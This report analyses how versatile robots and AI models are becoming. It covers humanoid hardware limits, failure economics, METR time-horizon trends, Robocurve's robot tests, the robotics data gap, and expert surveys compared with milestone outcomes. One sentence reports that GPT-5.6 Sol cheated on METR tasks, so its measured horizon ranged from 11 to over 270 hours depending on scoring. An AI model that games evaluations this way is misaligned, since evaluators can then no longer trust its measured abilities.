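A robot's motors limit how much it can lift, even if its AI model improves. Figure 03 can carry up to 20 kg, enough for laundry and most groceries but not for a washing machine or a person who has fallen. According to Fox, the robot weighs 61 kg and walks at up to 1.2 metres per second, slightly slower than most adults walk.

The battery lasts five hours, so the robot can't finish an eight-hour shift without recharging. If recharging took an hour, the robot could work 20 hours a day, and a factory would need six of them to match five machines that run on mains power. This hardly matters in a home, where the robot can charge overnight.

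Hands are probably a bigger limitation. Figure 03 has a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that detect forces as small as three grams. Such sensors could help with precise fitting, where language models that relied on cameras often failed. But the robot's policy also has to learn how to respond to the forces it senses. This is difficult partly because, as Brian Heater of the Association for Advancing Automation, a robotics trade group, told TechRadar, there is "not nearly enough data" to train robots in dexterity and mobile manipulation.

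More joints allow more kinds of movement, but they also give the machine more parts that can break. If each of $k$ joints has an independent chance $f$ of failing in a given month, the chance that at least one fails is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

If each joint had a 0.1% chance of failing each month (an invented figure), an arm with six joints would have a 0.6% chance of a breakdown that month. A humanoid with 40 joints, many of them in the hands, would have a 3.9% chance. Published records of how quickly humanoids wear out would be very useful. Humanoid designs are also going out of date fast. Figure scrapped most of its Figure 02 robots the year after it unveiled their successor.

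A robot must also carry its computer or depend on a connection to one elsewhere. According to AIAIAI.FYI, Multiverse Computing has made versions of π0.5 that are 60% smaller and run on a small computer whose 8 GB of memory was too little for the original. Multiverse reports that these versions score higher than the original on three public benchmarks. Onboard computing therefore looks like an easier limit to overcome than motors and hands.

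Safety is another reason humanoids often work in closed-off areas. A 61 kg machine can hurt someone just by falling on them. Heater told TechRadar that companies were working on a standard that would let such robots work near people without a fence. LiveNews.co.nz lists safety standards among the things holding humanoids back, along with training and maintenance costs and the lack of a strong business case, particularly in industry.

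TechRadar says a home humanoid costs about $20,000. Over three years, that is about $18 a day before repairs and electricity. If the robot attempts three chores a day and completes 56% of them, each finished chore costs about $11. If it attempts ten, each costs a little over $3. A household therefore has a strong reason to want a robot that can do many different chores, since no single chore comes up often enough to justify the price.

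### Legs, wheels or a fixed base

The usual argument for giving robots a human shape is that people designed buildings, tools and vehicles for their own bodies. A robot with legs can in principle use stairs and step over a hose, and one with hands can use an ordinary drill. Recordings of people may also be easier to use when the robot's body is similar to theirs. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because Generalist gets good results from human recordings on ordinary robot arms.

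Robots do most of their useful work with their hands and don't need legs for it. Heater told TechRadar that many robot companies are considering wheels instead, and TechRadar expected machines with two arms on a wheeled base to spread faster in manufacturing. Rolling takes less energy than walking, and a wheeled robot with a broad base usually stays upright when it loses power. Wheels have few drawbacks on a flat factory floor, but in a house with stairs they confine the robot to one storey.

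A fixed arm is the better choice when the work can come to the machine. Suppose a humanoid has to walk 30 metres for each of 500 operations in a shift. At 1.2 metres per second, it would spend about three and a half hours walking. With a fixed arm, a conveyor belt would bring the work to the machine instead.

The best body for a robot depends on how spread out its tasks are. Wheels are enough for a large share of tasks, including most work in warehouses, hospitals and shops. Legs look most valuable in homes and on building sites, where today's robots are least reliable.

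### Failures per shift

A 99% success rate can still mean frequent failures. With $n$ operations a shift and a success rate of $p$, the expected number of failures is $n(1-p)$. If failures are independent, the chance of a shift without any is $p^n$. For 500 operations a shift, a 99% success rate means five failures a shift on average, and 99.9% means one every two shifts.

The next table adds the invented but reasonable assumption that a person needs five minutes to deal with each failure. The last column divides an eight-hour shift by the time each robot needs.

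| Success rate | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift with none | Human time per robot | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | Practically 0% | 500 minutes | Fewer than 1 |
| 90% | 50 | Practically 0% | 250 minutes | 1 |
| 99% | 5 | 0.7% | 25 minutes | 19 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | 61% | 2.5 minutes | 192 |

In practice one person could look after fewer robots than this, because two may fail at the same time. At 80% the robot needs more than one full-time helper, so the factory would do better to give the helper the job. Going from 90% to 99% changes the economics completely, even though it looks like a small improvement on a benchmark chart.

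The time lost per failure matters as much as the failure rate. Five minutes is far too high an estimate when a robot fails to pick up an item and retries, but too low when it drops a car part into a moving line.

### Why a versatile robot may still get one job

Take a robot that does its usual job 99% of the time and fails five times a shift. Its owner now gives it a second job, which makes up 50 of its 500 operations. On that job it succeeds 80% of the time, the upper end of the range for π0.7 on new tasks. The expected number of failures is

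$$450\times0.01+50\times0.20=4.5+10=14.5$$

The second job makes up a tenth of the work but has nearly tripled the number of failures. At five minutes per failure, the time people spend dealing with them rises from 25 minutes a shift to more than 70. The owner could fine-tune the robot on the second job, but recovering the cost would take months if the job fills less than an hour a day.

Many factory jobs fill the whole shift, so the robot has no spare time for another job. Changing jobs may also require a different gripper and a new safety check. A manager with two full-time jobs to automate will often buy two robots and keep each on one job. API customers send a general language model one kind of request all day for the same reason.

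A versatile robot makes more sense when there are many small jobs. A workshop that makes 20 each of 25 different parts can't afford 25 machines, and at that scale it can tolerate more failures per part. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes demand for versatile robots as accelerating. Owners may want them partly because they can give a robot a different job next year, even if it does only one this year.

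For this reason, counting the jobs each robot does tends to understate how versatile the underlying models are. A manufacturer could sell the same robot, running the same model, for 50 jobs, and each customer might use it for only one. The time it takes to move a robot to its second job would be a better measure. Companies have begun to publish similar figures occasionally, such as the four days Almond needed for its part-smoothing robot.

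## Measured rates of improvement and how far they can be extended

Forecasts of versatility often start from a trend line. An analyst plots AI systems' scores against their release dates, fits a curve and calculates how long scores take to double. Two recent series are especially relevant to versatile machines. One tracks the length of the software tasks that language models can finish, and the other tracks how well they control a real robot.

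### How to fit a doubling time

The analyst first keeps only the record-setting systems, meaning those that beat everything before them. If system $i$ came out on day $t_i$ and scored $S_i$, the next step is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of the scores:

$$\ln S_i\approx a+b\,t_i,\qquad T=\frac{\ln 2}{b}$$

The slope $b$ is the growth rate per day, and $T$ is the doubling time. A slope of 0.01286, for example, gives $0.6931/0.01286\approx53.9$ days.

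Doubling only makes sense on a scale with a true zero, such as hours or dollars. Epoch AI's capabilities index has no true zero, so a score that is 11% higher doesn't mean a model is 11% more capable. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166 points on the index, which is 11% more than GPT-5's 150.

Keeping only the records also has a drawback, because the calculation then leaves out new systems that failed to set a record and the time that passed without progress.

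### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. For most of the tasks, METR pays professionals to work as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The professionals are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that would take a new hire two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the answers.

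An AI attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the AI completes a task that takes a person time $t$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

The 50% time horizon is the value of $t$ at which $p=0.5$. The left side is then zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These figures measure how long the tasks take humans, and AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster.

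The two horizons imply that $\beta$ is about 0.56. Extending the same curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, so this figure is only a rough illustration.

According to METR (2026), METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2023, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

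In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is close to what the earlier trend predicts. Starting from 17.4 hours in April and doubling every 129 days, the horizon would reach nearly 40 hours by early September, when Astra came out. The match may be partly luck, though, because the task sets differ.

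The older trend was less accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January it implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She guessed 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at about 40, the length of a working week. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. So a one-year extrapolation was too low by a factor of about two, because progress had sped up.

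### How far to trust the horizons

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve, but the slope of the fitted line, which determines the doubling time, would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, 2026) changed several assumptions about the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

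An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the measured growth would be slower than the real growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The measurements are weakest for long tasks. In the January set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most human times in the new set are also estimates. Cheating by the model can also make a result unusable. Metavert reports that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

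Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether every doubling of task length is an equal gain. They reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs, replacing $\log_2 t$ in the formula with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the curve was close to METR's straight line, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of the trend than on the recent part.

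Whether software is typical matters more for versatility. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about 2.3 years if its own horizon doubles every 129 days, and longer if progress there is slower.

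Even within AI research, results depend heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which complete, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve inference (running finished models). The 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, perhaps a tenth of the working week that METR reports.

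Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. According to Faisal, Naam estimates real-work horizons of about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

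METR's horizons probably overstate how much ordinary work people can hand over. Part of the slow growth could come from employees giving better models harder work, which would hold the success rate down while the models improved, and some tasks may have been impossible. But these effects are unlikely to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold.

METR's new tests support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and that its staff judged none of them useful. Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model was clearly below it. This is progress, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time.

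### Robocurve's tests on a real robot

The research group Robocurve applied METR's approach to robots. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested nine general-purpose language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They ran some models at several levels of reasoning effort or speed, for a total of 15 configurations.

The models controlled a real two-armed robot on six RoboDojo tasks: stacking bowls, storing objects in a safe, sorting objects, capping a pen, packing and pouring fruit, and standing up bottles. Each configuration had 20 attempts per task, for a total of 1,800 attempts across all configurations. As in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the models set target positions for the grippers. Safety software limited how far an arm could move at once. An attempt ended when the model finished or gave up, or after 40 actions.

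The robot earned credit for partial progress. In the safe task, each of the three objects was worth 25%, and closing the lid the last 25%. In each attempt, the robot kept the credit for the furthest step it reached, even if it later undid that step.

GPT-6 Astra graded the attempts from video, including its own, and Leet and colleagues report no comparison with human graders. If Astra overrated every model by the same proportion, the doubling time would not change, but if it overrated newer models more, progress would look faster than it was.

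The strongest models had mean scores of 45% to 48%. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 48.4%, 0.13 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5. The record score doubled every 53.9 days between July and October 2026, with a 95% interval of 36.1 to 59.5 days.

The estimate depends heavily on Gemini 4 Argon's tiny lead. To calculate the interval, Leet and colleagues redrew the attempts at random 20,000 times and refitted the line each time. In 45% of these samples, Gemini 4 Argon set a record and the doubling time was around 53 days. In the rest, it dropped out of the fit, leaving only records set by 22 September, and the doubling time was around 42 days. Oddly, progress looks faster when the latest model fails to improve on the record, even though the best score had barely moved since September in both cases.

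Speed and cost also improved. The fastest model in July completed 12.4 steps an hour, and the fastest in September completed 54.4. The lowest cost per step fell from $2.36 to $0.38 over a similar period. But different models hold these records.

| Model and setting | Steps per hour | Model fees per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort | 35.5 | $1.22 |
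| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 31.5 | $1.67 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.4 | $0.38 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1 | $0.97 |

Gemini 4 Argon was so slow that an arm sometimes overheated while holding an awkward position between commands.

Leet and colleagues fit a doubling time of 45.4 days to only four speed records. Using just the first and last would give about 27 days. They call the speed and cost trends exploratory, which seems right.

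### Where the exponential must fail

A score of 48% that doubled every 53.9 days would pass 100% in

$$53.9\times\log_2\frac{100}{48}\approx57\text{ days}$$

which is impossible. A logistic curve avoids this by levelling off at a ceiling $L$:

$$S(t)=\frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Here $k$ sets how steep the curve is, and $t_0$ is the day the score reaches half the ceiling. The next table shows three curves fitted to the same two points, 24% one doubling time ago and 48% now.

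| Days from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 100% | Logistic, ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −54 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 0 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 54 | 96% | 73% | 58% |
| 108 | 192% | 89% | 60% |

If the ceiling is 100%, the score takes about 114 days to reach 90% and 235 days to reach 99%, but the data so far can't determine the ceiling. METR says it did not fit a logistic curve to its own series for a similar reason. Growth in that series has not yet slowed, and small changes in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

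The bottle task may keep the highest achievable score on Robocurve below 100%. The bottles were near the limit of the robot's reach, and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt. In 180 attempts by the best configuration of each model, the robot stood one bottle upright six times and never stood up two. If every model continued to score zero on this task, the average score could not exceed 83%.

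The limit of 40 actions also lowers scores, and Leet and colleagues think a higher limit would almost certainly raise completion rates. They cite an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which Astra could also write programs and succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups. Leet and colleagues kept the limit because those attempts were slow and expensive.

### Partial progress and finished tasks

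A system's partial scores can rise steadily while it still finishes few tasks. Suppose a task has four equal steps, like the safe, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. If each step succeeds with probability $s$, the mean score is $(s+s^2+s^3+s^4)/4$, but the chance of finishing is $s^4$.

| Success rate per step | Mean score | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 73% | 48% | 28% |
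| 90% | 77% | 66% |
| 95% | 88% | 81% |

The action limit can make finished tasks even rarer. If a robot is allowed 40 actions for a four-step task and every step takes 16, it always completes two steps, so it scores 50% and never finishes. At 13 actions per step it scores 75% but still never finishes, while at 10 it finishes every time.

Robocurve's results look more like this second case. Leet and colleagues found that the models usually knew what to do next and made steady progress until they ran out of actions or made an error they could not undo, such as launching the pen lid out of reach. The weaker models wasted many actions; GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, closed its gripper on nothing in 64% of its grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. Full completion could therefore stay rare for several model releases and then rise quickly, although greater efficiency would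 not help models recover from errors like losing the pen lid.

### Computing power and faster research

These trends depend partly on developers using more computing power and doing more research. If spending on either levels off, progress will probably slow unless another source of improvement makes up for it.

AI's own contribution to research is one possible replacement. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR also estimates that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found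 most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that such acceleration may not last, because AI can supply more research labour but experiments also need computing power. He thinks the doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that computing power is a bottleneck, but that a shortage could still slow progress later.

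For robots, a shortage of computing power is only half the problem, because someone also has to collect data on movement.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, disputes the idea that robots will soon repeat the success of chatbots. According to The Robot Report, he expects the data gap to stop robots from gaining real-world skills as quickly as chatbots have improved.

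Van der Hoeven, in *Humanoid robots are advancing but face a massive data gap*, converts a large model's training data into the time a person would take to read it. Reading 12 trillion words at 230 words a minute, day and night, would take about 99,000 years. Robots have no comparable store of recorded movement.

The gap is large, but companies could close it within a decade if recordings of people count as robot data. A hundred thousand years of data is about 877 million hours. Generalist's half a million hours in April equaled 57 years. Figure's Index collection adds about 40 years of recordings a week. At that rate, it would take roughly 48 years to reach a hundred thousand, but it would take less than six if the weekly amount doubled every year.

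Counting hours ignores how varied the recordings are, and an hour of folding laundry doesn't contain the same amount of information as an hour of reading. Nobody has shown that robots need as many hours as language models do.

Goldberg's preferred solution is to collect data from robots that already do useful work. In a seminar abstract, he gives the example of Ambi Robotics, which has recorded 200,000 hours of data from machines that sorted 100 million parcels. He is affiliated with the company, so he has an interest in this approach. One advantage is that customers pay for the robots while the machines collect data, but parcel robots mostly produce data about parcels. Goldberg claims only that the data close the gap for a "practical subclass of robot skills".

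Simulation and generated video could supply more variety. In a blog post, Peike Li describes DreamGen, in which a video model started from one recorded pick-and-place task and generated scenes with new objects and rooms. After training on these scenes, a humanoid could perform 22 behaviours that nobody had demonstrated. Success rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of generated runs, so each doubling of the runs added the same number of percentage points but required twice as much computing as the doubling before. Generated video also has to show contact and friction accurately, or the robot will learn movements that fail on real objects.

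Robots may also need less movement data if they can use what language models already know. *WTF are Robotics Foundation Models!?* describes how Google's RT-2 picked up a toy dinosaur when someone asked for the "extinct animal", although it hadn't learned the phrase from any robot recording. In August 2026, FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* argued that the most advanced language models could overtake robotics companies' own models. Weeks later, Astra led RoboDojo's simulated tasks without any demonstrations.

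But text and photographs contain very little information about the forces in a fingertip, and Astra was worse at precise movements than at following open instructions. Goldberg's argument therefore seems strongest for precise work with the hands.

### How far ahead each series can go

METR's series is the most suitable for extrapolation because it covers years of models and its measure, human working time, has no natural ceiling. The table starts from a 40-hour horizon and shows growth at METR's estimated doubling time and at both ends of its 95% interval.

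| Time ahead | Doubling every 158 days | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 104 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 200 hours | 280 hours | 460 hours |
| Two years | 980 hours | 2,000 hours | 5,200 hours |
| Five years | 120,000 hours | 730,000 hours | 7.7 million hours |

Extending the trend by one year is reasonable, allowing for an error of at least a factor of two, like the one in 2026. Extending it by two years is much more speculative, since a 2,000-hour task takes one person about a year and almost nobody could afford to time enough people on such tasks. The five-year figures have little meaning, because the middle one is more than 350 years of work, and a large team would usually divide up a project of that size. All of these figures apply to well-defined software tasks at 50% reliability, and Naam's evidence is a good reason not to apply them to ordinary office work.

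Robocurve's doubling time can be extended perhaps two or three months ahead, which is enough to predict that the next strong models will probably score higher. After that, the ceiling matters more than the growth rate. A longer forecast would need harder tasks, a higher action limit and at least a year of results, preferably with the share of tasks finished as the main measure. The speed and cost trends rest on so few models that they shouldn't be extended at all.

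The hours of recorded robot and human movement could keep growing quickly for several years, because companies can pay more people to record themselves. But nobody has yet published a reliable curve relating those hours to success rates on unfamiliar physical tasks, so even an accurate forecast of how much data there will be would leave robots' future abilities very uncertain.

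## Expert surveys, forecasting platforms and their record

Fitted trends are reliable for a year or two at best, so a forecast for 2040 has to rest largely on human judgement. AI researchers have been predicting dates for human-level machines since the 1960s, and some of those predictions can now be checked. They include large errors in both directions. Recent forecasts were mostly too cautious about mathematics and software, and too optimistic about robots that handle objects.

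### The largest surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has led four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016, in which 21% of the 1,634 people contacted replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third, from 2023, in which 15% of about 20,000 replied. Grace ran the fourth in 2024, but its results were not yet out when she published her *FAQ* on the method in October 2025.

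Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller, randomly chosen group estimated when "full automation of labour" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage.

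The dates below are the years by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. They come from the journal version of the 2023 results, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Survey | Replies | Machines better at every task | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

To combine the answers, the researchers took three points from each person, such as the years by which that person saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. They fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through each person's points and averaged the curves:

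$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i(t)$$

Respondents can disagree deeply without the average showing it. In 2023, the average forecast was a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2027. The average would have been the same if one respondent in ten had been certain of this and the other nine had ruled it out.

The question format also changed the answers. Half the respondents estimated years for fixed probabilities, and the other half estimated probabilities for fixed years. In 2023 the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and the 2047 date partly reflects that choice.

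### The 69-year gap

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. The chance of full automation by any given year should be at least as high as the chance of high-level machine intelligence. Yet in the 2023 survey, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later than the one for tasks, and the gap was even wider in 2016 and 2022. The two groups were random samples of the same researchers, so a difference of opinion between them can't explain the gap.

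Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the difference between the answers to the two questions. People who answered the occupation question had first given dates for four specific jobs and named a job they expected to be among the last automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. Only people who answered the other question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupation".

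The last explanation would matter most for robots, because it would make 2047 a forecast mainly about software. But the jobs respondents named as the last to be automated give it little support, since researchers worried about physical work would presumably have named manual trades such as plumbing. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare practitioners came third, and management and the arts came next.

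Grace and colleagues tried a third method, in which respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a researcher thinks her field covered 20% of the distance in five years, the remaining 80% would take another 20 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the question about tasks than to the 93 from the question about occupations. This is some reason to prefer the earlier date, although each respondent projected progress only in their own field.

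### Who answered

The response rate was 15%, so the people who replied could differ from those who didn't. To address this, the researchers offered $50, kept the invitation vague and compared the backgrounds of the two groups. People in industry, some of whom work with models that the public hasn't seen, were only 61% as likely to reply as the average. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and those who replied expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. In 2016, the difference between Asia and North America had been 44 years.

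Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 had given a great deal of thought to when such machines would arrive. Enthusiasts therefore probably did not drive the result, but most of the answers were quick guesses by people with no training in forecasting. The surveys show that AI researchers do not agree on a date. They are good evidence of what researchers believe, but much weaker evidence of when anything will happen. Grace herself calls the forecasts rough estimates, but argues that they are still worth having because every policy on AI depends on guesses about the future.

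Earlier surveys had worse samples. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, whose median date for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person was 2040. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Toby Walsh (2017) noted that only 29 of their 170 respondents were leading AI researchers, while 72 came from a conference devoted to building AGI. Walsh's own survey included robotics specialists, whose median date was 2065, compared with 2061 for other AI experts.

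Experts' forecasts have sometimes moved later. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that returned to some of the 2016 respondents. Their combined forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier. A forecast that can shift this much in a little over a year shouldn't be trusted to within a decade.

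### Forecasts for physical work and for many tasks

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, which are easier to check. In 2016, respondents expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by 2022. They expected a robot with non-specialized hardware to build any LEGO set from its instructions by 2024, and a two-legged robot to beat the fastest runners over five kilometres of city streets by 2028. Among whole occupations, they expected truck driving to become automatable by 2027, retail sales by 2031 and surgery by 2053.

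The 2023 survey added a milestone for a robot that can install the electrical wiring in a new house after a one-sentence request. Respondents put this 17 years away, in 2040. None of the milestones covered general housework, so the laundry milestone is the closest to a forecast for a household robot.

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) came closest to measuring versatility directly. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of all the tasks humans are paid to do could feasibly be taken over by machines.

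| Year | Share of paid tasks that machines could do (median answers) |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 21.5% |
| 2023 | 40% |
| 2028 | 60% |
| 2043 | 90% |
| 2068 | 99% |

According to these answers, going from 21.5% to 90% takes 25 years, and the next nine percentage points take another 25. A date for "every task" is therefore mostly a forecast about the few hardest tasks, and a machine could be extremely versatile decades before that date. The 2023 figure is hard to check because there is no agreed count of feasible tasks. Records of how people use Claude can't provide one, because they cover only the tasks people attempt.

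### How the milestones turned out

The table compares ten milestones with events up to December 2026. A milestone is "on time" if the first public result that fits its wording came within two years of the 50% date. It is "late" if more than two years have passed since that date without such a result. Dates come from the 2016 survey unless marked otherwise.

| Milestone | 50% date | Evidence | Verdict |
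|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat elite professionals at six-player poker in 2019 | On time |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set in 2020 | Early |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex wrote programs of this kind in 2021 | Early |
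| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | Early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human score was 90 | Early |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 (2023 survey) | An OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026 | Early |
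| Build a website that takes payments, from scratch | 2028 (2023 survey) | By February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could finish about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours | Probably early |
| Beat the best StarcraftII players from video of the screen | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but it received game data directly and did not beat the very best players | Late |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | π0.7 folded shirts in 80% of attempts on an unfamiliar robot, but nobody has shown a robot matching shop staff for quality and speed | Late |
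| Build any LEGO set from instructions | 2024 | No robot has shown this, and Astra succeeded in only 37% of RoboDojo's precision attempts | Late |

These ten are the milestones with the clearest public evidence, so they aren't a fair sample of the whole list. The largest errors were on the Putnam competition and open problems, where respondents' forecasts were about 24 years too late. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November 2026. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey gave as examples of long-standing problems.

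Another mathematical milestone is harder to judge. In 2023 respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and on its own, including choosing what to prove. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, but according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems to work on. AI can clearly prove publishable theorems about two decades earlier than respondents expected, but these manuscripts don't show that a model can choose good questions.

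A milestone forecast in 2016 can be at most ten years late so far but could have arrived decades early, so the largest errors visible today are bound to be early arrivals. The table is therefore not fair evidence that researchers err more often by being cautious. The "late" verdicts are also less certain than the "early" ones, because the surveys counted a task as "feasible" if a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Few laboratories have any reason to compete with shop assistants at folding clothes. Similarly, DeepMind stopped developing AlphaStar, so the StarCraft milestone may be late only because nobody finished the work.

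Laundry is different because several well-funded companies have worked on it for years. The two late milestones that need a robot also involve soft or small objects and precise contact, which robots handle badly in current tests.

DeepMind used a single method, Agent57, for all 57 Atari games but trained it separately on each one, which produced 57 specialists. A milestone can therefore come early without any one system becoming more versatile.

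### Forecasts that were too hopeful

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Programs of the time could prove theorems in logic and play passable draughts. Seeing a cup and picking it up turned out to be much harder for machines, and robots still often fail at it. People find logic and draughts harder than picking up a cup, so it was natural to assume that machines would too.

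Carmakers made a similar mistake. In 2016 Ford promised cars without steering wheels or pedals for ride-hailing by 2021, but in 2022 it closed Argo AI, which was developing the software. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not.

Waymo did open a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. The forecasters were roughly right about when a car could first drive itself somewhere, but wrong about how soon it could do so almost anywhere, because that also meant handling rare situations, adapting to new cities and satisfying regulators. A robot that clears tables in one building is at a similar stage, and the date of its first success shouldn't be mistaken for the date when it will work in most homes.

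Company leaders still tend to give early dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Musk's forecast that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Amodei's forecast looks very unlikely to come true if it includes physical work, which makes up a large share of what people do. It is much more plausible for computer work, though models still fail many long office jobs.

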